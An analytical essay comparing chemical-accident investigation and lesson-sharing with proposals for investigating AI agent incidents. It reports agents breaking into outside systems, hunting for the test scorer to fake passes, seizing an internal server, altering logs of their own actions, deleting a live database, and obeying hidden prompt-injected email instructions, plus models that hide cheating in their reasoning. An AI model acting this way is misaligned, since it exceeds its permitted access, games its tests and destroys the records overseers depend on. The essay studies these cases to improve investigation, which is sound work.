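OSHA's Process Safety Management standard requires an employer to start investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours. The team must include someone who knows the process and, if the incident involved a contractor's work, one of the contractor's employees. The employer has to keep the team's report and review it with the workers whose jobs it affects. But the report only has to list the "factors that contributed" to the incident, so a company could arguably comply with a report that stops at an engineer's mistake.

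The EPA tried to close this gap in 2017 by adding a root-cause requirement to its Risk Management Program. In 2019 it removed the requirement, along with the other major accident prevention duties it had added, citing security, cost and consistency with other regulations. In 2024 it restored the requirement for sites that have had an accident.

The EPA's February 2026 proposal would keep the requirement for root-cause analysis. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) does not list root-cause analysis among the affected provisions, and its fact sheet, *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*, still gives 10 May 2027 as the compliance date. However, the proposal would end a duty to consult employees about how to act on an investigation's recommendations. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year, according to its guide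 *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Even if the 2027 date holds, no company will have had to comply until ten years after the EPA first adopted the requirement.

European accident reports have also tended to leave out underlying causes. In two papers published in 2009 and 2010, Jacobsson, Sales and Mushtaq reread reports in the EU register, then called MARS. They worked backwards from the direct cause of each accident to weaknesses in safety management, and often identified underlying causes that the original report had not named. The reports therefore contained unused lessons, but readers of a short report can only infer what managers did, because they can't interview anyone or ask for the maintenance budget.

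### The company or an independent board

A company can investigate quickly and in detail because it has the records and understands its own process. The CSB took 15 months to report on Monaca. It also investigates only a few accidents a year, whereas a company can look into every small event. But a company's investigators work for the managers whose decisions they may have to criticise. BP, for example, treated only two of the eight earlier releases at Texas City as safety incidents.

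An outside board can be blunter than the company it investigates. In August 2025 an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people. The board's chairperson blamed an improvised procedure, poor siting and ineffective safety management, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026). A company facing possible lawsuits from injured workers would find it hard to publish that about itself.

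This case for a board rests mostly on incentives. A better test would compare a company's own report with the board's report on the same accident and count the management causes that appear in only one. Meanwhile, it makes sense to use both, with companies investigating everything and the board investigating the few accidents that others can learn the most from.

The law protects the CSB's independence. The president appoints its five members for fixed five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and they must have expertise in subjects such as safety engineering, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* explains. These protections don't guarantee the board staff or money. At the start of June 2026, it had two members and a budget of $14 million, according to Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical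 disaster*. President Trump had left the other three seats empty and was trying for the sixth time to end the board's funding.

The White House told Sherwood that the CSB is redundant, and unconstitutional because it is independent of the president. Republicans in Congress proposed cutting the board's budget by more than 40% rather than closing it. NSPE reports that Congress had rejected the previous attempt to close the board and kept its funding level for 2026. The American Chemistry Council, which had asked the EPA to take down its map of hazardous plants, lobbied to keep the board and called its reports a valuable resource. That is fairly good evidence that the board offers something OSHA and the EPA don't, since chemical companies would otherwise have little reason to defend an agency that criticises them.

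The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's funding was certain only until 30 September, but it was still operating on 12 November, when it released a safety video. Its investigations usually take six to 18 months, so one that starts in the spring can outlast the year's budget. Anyone designing a similar board for AI should consider funding it for several years at a time.

### The causes of an agent incident

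Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this kind of analysis to agents. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one job to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
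- Contextual factors belong to a particular job. The task may be unclear, the agent may have more access than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, made a bad decision or carried out an action incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the model has a human-like mind.

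Claude's attacks on the real company in Irregular's tests show how the groups are related. The misleading instructions and the shared company name were contextual factors. Claude still concluded that the target was real, so its error was in deciding to continue, not in understanding the situation. The system factor would be whatever in its training made that decision likely. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented these attacks, but only a change to the model would make Claude stop in other situations where it knows the target is real.

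The framework draws on human-factors methods, including an aviation scheme with separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole, but none of its own three groups covers management decisions, which chemical investigators would examine most closely. It therefore has no obvious place for the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up, or for the reasons nobody checked the connection. An investigation that ended with "the model made a bad decision" would repeat the mistake of stopping at operator error. A fourth group for decisions by the developer, the deployer and the tester would fix this.

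### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of record. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning and the results from its tools. System documentation gives the model's exact version, settings and recent changes. Investigators may also need access to the model itself. Tool records describe what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access to it, and any errors.

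The incident report would include the model version, the basic settings, a description of the tools and an edited log. Because full logs can contain customers' private information, the developer or deployer would keep them, along with the more sensitive documents, for investigators to request.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why public information isn't enough to find a root cause. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Better detection might fix the first problem but not the second. Microsoft repaired the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that judging whether the repair was adequate would require the logs, the model's reasoning and the records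 of what Microsoft changed.

Logs can help investigators only if they still exist when the investigation starts. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. If a customer's agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal and nobody had noticed for 84 days, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted almost eight weeks before the discovery.

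### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they worked and what they found. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published the report on 26 August.

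They planned to finish in two days, using about 285 transcripts (records of single agents' runs) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported gaps in this set, and OpenAI later supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra transcripts let them correct some of their mistakes. For example, they had thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

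To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the set contained a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. This check is worth copying because investigators can use it to test a company's claim to have handed over everything, even if they don't have access to all its systems.

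The investigators could not read all this material because many of the transcripts were several times longer than the Bible. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that took time to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the action was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them deliberately. Future investigators could reduce this risk by having a model from a different developer read a sample of the same transcripts.

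OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI investigated and responded. The investigation therefore did not cover the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, after agents had taken control of an internal server. An equivalent investigation at Monaca would have covered the valves and the engineer but not Shell's choice of controls.

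OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their text notes this. They also say they knew a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for admitting the pressure, but a board with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to feel it.

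| | CSB at Monaca | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Legal powers to enter, demand documents and question witnesses | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | Set by the board | Dates set by OpenAI, questions agreed with it |
| Company's management decisions | Included | Excluded |
| Control over publication | The board, within trade-secret rules | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
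| Time from incident to report | 15 months | About six weeks |

Even this limited investigation helped explain the breach. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to find the answers to their exercises. Their explanation is that many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed and were looking for a way to fake a pass. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its exercises may be impossible. Removing those exercises might have taken away the agents' reason to look for the scoring method, which hiding the answers better would not have done.

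### What is easier than in a plant, and what is harder

As with near misses, an investigator can test such an explanation by running the agents again. Suppose engineers give 200 agents impossible exercises and another 200 solvable ones. If 60 agents in the first group try to break out and six in the second do, the impossible exercises clearly make attempts more likely. The engineers could then test the instructions and the tools in the same way, changing one at a time.

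Rare behaviour is much harder to reproduce. Claude's break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500, so an investigator would need roughly 70,000 fresh runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Starting each run from a saved point shortly before the break-in would reduce the number of runs needed, but it would hide any earlier causes. The Hugging Face breach is even harder to reproduce because hundreds of agents influenced one another.

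The METR and Redwood team could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant the investigators could not test their explanations on the model responsible for most of the attack.

An agent's logs can be far more detailed than a plant's. A furnace's instruments record temperatures and valve positions, but not what an engineer noticed on the screen. An agent's log can include every command and everything the model read, but it may still be incomplete. Most of the OpenAI transcripts were missing some activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

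Even with a perfect log, investigators would still face the hardest question, which is why the model acted as it did. There is no agreed explanation of model behavior, whereas chemists can explain why gas ignites when it meets a flame. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem.

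The same model can also act differently each time it receives the same task. A cause may therefore make an incident more likely without making it certain, so if a problem does not recur after a fix, that is only weak evidence that the fix worked. If a problem occurs on average once in 23,500 runs, there is a 65% chance that it will not appear in 10,000 runs even if the fix did nothing.

A model's written reasoning can help investigators, but it does not always match the process that produced its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach wrote openly about their plans, so their reasoning was probably informative, but other models may be less open. Investigators should check written reasoning against what the agent did, as they would a witness statement.

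### Making investigation and evidence compulsory

Developers have most of the information needed to investigate their agents, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some findings and may not use the best methods. They recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the models and documents involved in a serious incident. Because this is only a recommendation, developers would still decide when to grant access. A law could give that decision to an independent board, which would also choose its own cases, set the scope of each investigation and publish its findings.

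Such a board could be small. If each investigation used as much computing as the OpenAI one, six a year would cost $2.4 million in credits at the same prices, or about a sixth of the CSB's budget. Finding qualified people would be harder, since many of them work for the companies under investigation or hope to. The board would also need models without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Those restrictions initially hindered the METR and Redwood team, as they had Hugging Face's staff.

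Companies might cooperate less with a board that could compel them to. The METR and Redwood team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming, but a researcher under a legal order may bring a lawyer and answer only the exact question asked. It would help to bar the board's conclusions from being used in damages suits, as American law does for the CSB. The board could also let companies investigate most incidents themselves and use its powers only when an incident is serious or a company's own report looks no further than the model's behaviour.

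A duty to preserve evidence is easier to justify, because it costs less and helps every kind of investigation. At the Longview mill, workers were still dismantling the tank and preserving evidence almost six months after it failed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). Digital evidence can disappear much faster, since an automatic reset can erase part of a log in seconds.

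At OpenAI, agents had altered some of the records of their own actions, so operators need to store evidence where no agent can change it. They should send each action directly to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone using the agent's accounts edit or delete old ones. Operators also need to copy evidence early. When OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought agents probably hadn't changed the messages in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

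The duty should also require developers to keep the exact version of the model involved, with its settings and surrounding software, and to let investigators run it in a sealed environment. Locking the model away protects the public from it but also prevents investigators from rerunning it, which is their main advantage over investigators of chemical accidents.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs more investigation or when agents do riskier work. They don't say how long the default should be. Six months would have covered the delays in the known cases of 2026, the longest of which was about five months. But keeping every customer's conversations for that long would seriously intrude on privacy. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations on the normal schedule and keep a six-month record of the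 outside systems each agent contacted, the credentials it used and the commands it sent.

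## Sharing lessons between operators

Even a good investigation protects only one site unless people at other sites learn of its findings and act on them. The chemical industry has often failed to do this, even between two plants of the same company.

### The warning that did not reach Bhopal

On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of its plant at Institute, West Virginia. Like the Bhopal plant, the Institute plant made and stored methyl isocyanate. The survey described how water could get into the storage tanks and start a runaway reaction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*, a memo of the same date shows that some officials doubted staff could respond fast enough to save a tank. Representative Henry Waxman made the memo public early in 1985.

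Union Carbide's safety director, Jackson Browning, said the company had "no reason to share" the survey with Bhopal's managers. The main flaw was a cooling system that could leak water into the tanks, and Browning said that Bhopal did not use it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat* reports. Because this admission embarrassed the company, it is good evidence that the survey stayed in the United States, though people in Bhopal may have heard about the danger in some other way.

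The company's reason for not sharing the survey is less convincing. In *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis for a survivors' charity, process safety specialist Bloch notes that engineers had built the Bhopal plant from the Institute plant's blueprints. Bloch also uses a diagram of the Bhopal plant to trace a route by which cooling water could have reached the tanks. Even if Browning was right about the cooling system, water could get in by other routes, and workers at Bhopal regularly flushed the connected pipes with water.

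They did this because of a series of small changes, which Bloch and Vaughen (2024) reconstruct in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. To save money, the builders had made the tanks' vent pipes from carbon steel instead of stainless steel. A constant flow of nitrogen kept air out, so the pipes didn't rust. Later the plant stopped using its unreliable transfer pumps and pushed the chemical out of the tanks with nitrogen pressure. This required closing the vent valves, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. Air got in, the pipes rusted, and the rust turned methyl isocyanate vapour into a solid that clogged them. Workers then washed out the solid with water.

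Indian government scientists concluded in 1985 that staff accepted this washing as routine and did not appreciate the danger of water getting in. Union Carbide's investigators blamed 120 to 240 gallons of water in the tank, which they said could have entered by accident or sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*.

Union Carbide seems to have asked whether Bhopal had the same faulty equipment, when it should have asked whether water could get into Bhopal's tanks by any route. Managers in Connecticut or West Virginia may not have known that workers in India were flushing pipes. The people at the receiving plant are usually better able to judge whether a warning applies to them, so the sender should let them decide.

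Nobody can know whether the survey would have prevented the disaster. Union Carbide listed seven safeguards at Bhopal, including refrigeration, a temperature alarm and a spare tank, but Bloch argues that nearly all of them depended on one unreliable pump. A warning about slow responses might have led somebody to notice this, or managers might have filed the warning without acting on it. Even the West Virginia plant kept storing methyl isocyanate until 2011, despite several accidents, according to Tyabji's *Hazard Concerns* (2012).

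### Accidents that recur after a public warning

Publishing a warning lets other companies learn from it, but similar accidents can still follow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals used far more oxygen than usual, and fires became much more common because materials burn fiercely in oxygen-rich air. In January 2021 the European Commission's chemical accident researchers published a bulletin about the danger. In the presentation *Understanding our chemical accident risks*, Wood, who co-wrote the bulletin, counts 18 more fires in the following months, 11 of them fatal. One in North Macedonia killed 14 people that September.

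Wood counts 46 fires in total from May 2020, so 28 came before the bulletin. The rate fell from three or four a month before it to about two a month afterwards. The bulletin may have helped, but the number of patients on oxygen also rose and fell with each wave of infection. Most of the fires were in developing countries, where hospital managers had little reason to read a bulletin from a European office that deals with chemical plants.

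The bulletin did more good through the World Health Organization, which hospitals already listened to. In April 2021, after the Commission's researchers intervened, the WHO added advice on oxygen risks to its guidance and training. Outsiders had changed their practice within three months, which is fast for accident reporting.

Overfilled tanks are a different problem, because every operator already knows that a tank can overflow. The CSB's 2007 report on Texas City explained in detail how workers had overfilled a tower while its instruments gave misleading readings. Wood describes a European accident from 2016 or later in which three devices failed to detect an overflow. Somebody had turned off the high-level alarm, the second alarm did not match the position of the overflow valve, and a detector in the spill containment area missed the liquid.

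Another report on the importance of alarms would probably not have prevented this. In a small study of 21 tank-storage incidents, the Commission's researchers found that the most common underlying problems involved knowledge, such as poor training, missing documents and staff who had come to accept deviations. Wood argues that large companies and the public already have plenty of accident information, and companies should invest in the skills and tools to use it.

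Regulators can miss basic lessons too. At a 2024 seminar for European inspectors in The Hague, some participants said the most important lesson was that any valve can leak. *Lessons Learnt from Industrial Accidents 2024 Seminar Final Report* (Jordaan, 2024) records that not everyone knew this and recommends valve training for all inspectors of Seveso sites.

### How the chemical channels compare

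| Channel | Who contributes | Who can read it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMARS | National authorities | Anyone, without company names | Often two to three years |
| European bulletins | The Commission's researchers | Anyone | Varies; about eight months after the first fires in the oxygen case |
| ARIA (France) | A French government bureau | Anyone | About 150 new events a month |
| CSB recommendations | The CSB | Anyone | Usually with the final report, after 6 to 18 months |
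| CCPS incident database | Participating companies | Participating companies | Whenever a company submits a report |

An eMARS report takes three years on average, including investigation, internal review and translation, according to the European Commission. Its 2025 report on the directive gives a shorter range of six months to two years. Either way, a plant with the same fault may have an accident before its operator can read about the first one.

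France's ARIA database is far larger than eMARS. It holds about 60,000 incidents, 90% of them French, and grows by about 1,800 a year, while eMARS gained 87 published events for the four years from 2019 to 2022. Ten people and four contractors run ARIA. They collect the reports, look for root causes, publish lessons and help write regulations. ARIA files can also name the company involved, as in the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's file on Bhopal, *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014).

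A large database that includes small events can reveal a new kind of problem sooner. Wood found two accidents linked to the pandemic in eMARS, both at companies with unusually high production. ARIA had another 19 to which Covid-19 measures had contributed. The causes included delayed maintenance and workers doing unfamiliar tasks without a colleague to check them. Together, the 21 cases are enough to show some common causes, while the two in eMARS could easily have been a coincidence.

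The CSB follows up on its advice more closely than the organizations that run the databases do. It addresses each recommendation to a named company, trade association or agency, and keeps it open until the board votes on the response. The board can also close a recommendation after an unacceptable response, so a closed recommendation hasn't always been adopted. OSHA and the EPA must answer recommendations in writing within 180 days but can refuse to adopt them, and companies don't have to answer.

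The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) runs a private database that lets member companies read each other's incident reports if they contribute their own. This can encourage candour because journalists and customers can't read the reports. But it excludes companies that don't take part, which may include those that most need help, and outsiders can't check how members use what they read.

Readers of these databases mostly have no duty to act on what they learn. The main exception is the Seveso Directive, which requires operators of upper-tier sites to review past accidents with the same substances and processes in their safety reports and to describe the specific measures they have taken to prevent similar ones. They must review these reports at least every five years. Lower-tier sites, which make up 57% of the total, don't have to write a safety report.

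A manufacturer can sometimes warn operators much more directly. A small European hydrogen plant had an explosion in its electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Jordaan reports that damage from assembly and chemical deposits had blocked narrow channels in the stack, the core of the machine. Part of the stack overheated, the membrane failed, and the two gases mixed and exploded. The manufacturer warned every other site that used the stack and changed how it built them.

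The plant was too small at the time to fall under the Seveso Directive, so its accident did not have to appear in eMARS. The manufacturer still reached the right people because it knew who had bought the stack.

### Whether reporting reduced accidents

The European Commission cites its falling accident counts as evidence that the Seveso Directive works. Even if accidents have fallen, the counts don't show that reporting was the cause, because the directive also requires inspections, emergency plans and the closure of seriously deficient sites.

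Late publication accounts for much of the apparent fall. Wood's chart of the data as of October 2021 shows seven published major accidents for 2019 and five for 2020. The Commission's 2025 report lists 16 for each year. Wood gives an average of 33 major accidents a year for 2014 to 2018, apparently including reports that authorities had not yet published. The Commission counted 28 a year for 2000 to 2014, so the figures for 2014 to 2018 don't show a fall.

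The longer record is also fairly flat, with between 19 and 37 published accidents every year from 1988 to 2018. But the EU admitted many new members during that time, so the rate per site could have fallen while the total stayed steady. That rate is hard to calculate because the early site counts use different definitions.

Inspections could also explain any real improvement. Authorities inspected 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years in 2019–2022, up from 65% in 2015–2018. They inspected 65% of upper-tier sites annually, down from 69%. If inspections prevent accidents, lower-tier sites should have improved more than upper-tier ones. The Commission could check this once the late reports are in, though the pandemic disrupted both inspections and production.

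The industry also changed. The United Kingdom left the EU, and nine countries ordered 67 sites to stop operating. Such changes can reduce the number of accidents even if no engineer reads a report.

The evidence that reports lead to new rules and guidance is much better than the evidence that they reduce accidents. The second Seveso Directive's management duties and the World Health Organization's oxygen advice both came from studying past accidents. A better test of the final step would follow one lesson. The Commission could send a bulletin about a faulty type of valve to a random half of the sites that use it, and have inspectors check all of them a year later. If 60% of the sites that received the bulletin had replaced the valve, compared with 20% of the others, the bulletin would clearly have worked. (The other half should get it immediately if the danger is urgent.)

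A misleading decline in accident numbers can do harm because, as Jordaan notes, the widespread belief that accidents are falling makes it harder to keep people focused on safety.

### One model, many operators

AI models are more like the electrolyser stack than a chemical plant. Two plants with the same design age differently, and their managers change them in different ways, as happened at Institute and Bhopal. But when thousands of companies use the same version of a hosted model, a fault in that version is present in all their agents at once.

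Each company may still see very few incidents. Suppose 5,000 companies each run an agent 100 times a day, and the agent breaks into an outside system once in 23,500 runs, the rate Anthropic found in its hacking tests. There would be about 21 break-ins a day, but any one company would have one only about every eight months and would probably treat it as a fluke. (Ordinary office work probably has a much lower rate, but the same reasoning applies.) Only the developer could put the cases together, and only if its customers reported them or it could see their logs.

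A developer can also distribute a fix much faster than a chemical equipment maker. The hydrogen plant restarted with different stacks in March 2024, nearly three years after the old ones first leaked fluid. A developer that hosts its model can change it for all its customers within a day, without visiting their sites.

Such a fix has limits. Developers can't change copies of open models that people have already downloaded, and some customers stay on old versions of hosted ones. If an agent has too much access to a company's files, the company has to fix that itself. A hurried update can also put a new fault into every agent at once, so developers should test a fix on a small share of their users first.

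The most useful message about a fault in a model is often a direct notice from the developer to every company that runs it. The notice could name the affected versions, describe what the agents did, and suggest a temporary limit on their access. If the fault is in a shared tool, the supplier should send the notice, as Irregular did in July 2026 when it told several developers about the break-ins in its tests.

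### Competitors and attackers

Developers also need to warn each other, because their models and tests can share weaknesses. Competition discourages this. Chemical companies compete too, but telling a rival about a corroded valve reveals little about the product. An AI developer that explains how its agents escaped may reveal how it trains or tests them, and rivals can use the incident to win its customers.

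Competition is only part of the explanation. Union Carbide's two plants were not rivals in any ordinary sense, yet the warning didn't reach Bhopal. Developers have also cooperated when an incident affected several of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), which means the work began some time after the July break-ins.

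Attackers are a greater concern for AI developers than for most chemical companies. Someone who reads the exact text that makes an agent reveal passwords can send it to thousands of companies the same day, while a criminal who reads about a leaking valve still has to get into a plant that has one. This is another reason to withhold the attack method until those who can fix the problem have done so.

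### Who receives lessons about AI agents

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement has the narrowest group of recipients, the Forum's six member companies. It limits sharing to three subjects: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or safeguards. This restriction should make it easier to share with a rival, and the Forum says it designed the scheme to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

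The three subjects don't cover some of the most useful lessons of 2026. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access, for example, doesn't fit easily under a model's weaknesses, outside threats or dangerous capabilities. A member could choose not to report it without breaking the agreement, even though other developers were using the same contractor. Companies that run agents on members' models don't receive the reports. The Forum plans to include more developers and to explore sharing with governments.

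The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 would reach more people. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents to developers. With such a channel, the RubyGems team could have sent its evidence to the developers it suspected, instead of waiting four months for outside researchers to identify the likely source. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments, but it is voluntary.

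Anyone can read the Agent Incident Registry, but it covers only events that were already public. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One record covers a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

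The registry can show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a well-known test of agents whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker planting instructions for the agent. The registry has 92 failures that no attacker set off, and 87 of them did real harm. A developer that relied on that test alone would miss this kind of accident.

The records can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. The mix of records also depends heavily on who publishes. Among cases where a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding records from one research website raises that share to 31%. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on whether a safeguard worked, which is one of the first things a chemical engineer would ask. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents. Their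 planned independent process for correcting errors was not yet running in September.

Broader public databases rely on the news and on volunteers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the OECD finds cases by monitoring the media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept reports from the public. The OECD defines an event as an incident only if it did harm, though its monitor also includes hazards. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, so the two totals aren't comparable.

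The Commission's researchers also monitor the news, and found 1,091 chemical accidents worldwide in 2020. News coverage is much less useful for finding incidents involving AI agents, because even the victims may not notice a break-in.

| Channel | Who contributes | Who receives it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | The same six developers | Leaves out companies that run agents, and some organisational failures |
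| Federal guidance | Developers that choose to follow it | Affected parties, the government and the public | Voluntary |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers using public sources | Anyone | Little information on safeguards |
| News-based databases | Journalists and the public | Anyone | Misses events that outsiders can't see |

None of these channels requires anyone to act on a lesson, or even to confirm whether they have read it. GovAI similarly concludes that current reporting laws don't reliably lead to safety improvements across the industry. The problem is also international. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

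The new organisations companies have proposed may not fill this gap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its standards could turn lessons into common practice, but companies outside the group would have no duty to follow them.

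Other proposals borrow from cybersecurity. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises suggestions that companies and campaign groups sent to NIST. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network want a public list of AI weaknesses modelled on CVE, the catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. A bank could then look up known flaws in the model behind its agents. The Agentic Futures Initiative proposes sharing information through the existing centres where companies in one industry warn each other about attacks.

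A list or a sharing centre would still let developers ignore the warning. A regulator could prevent this by adapting the 180-day rule for CSB recommendations. After a serious incident, it could send a short notice to every large developer and require a written answer within 30 days. Each developer would have to say whether it had looked for the same problem, which records it had searched and what it had found. Thirty days should be enough for a first answer, since Anthropic found its first three break-ins within about a day of starting its search in July.
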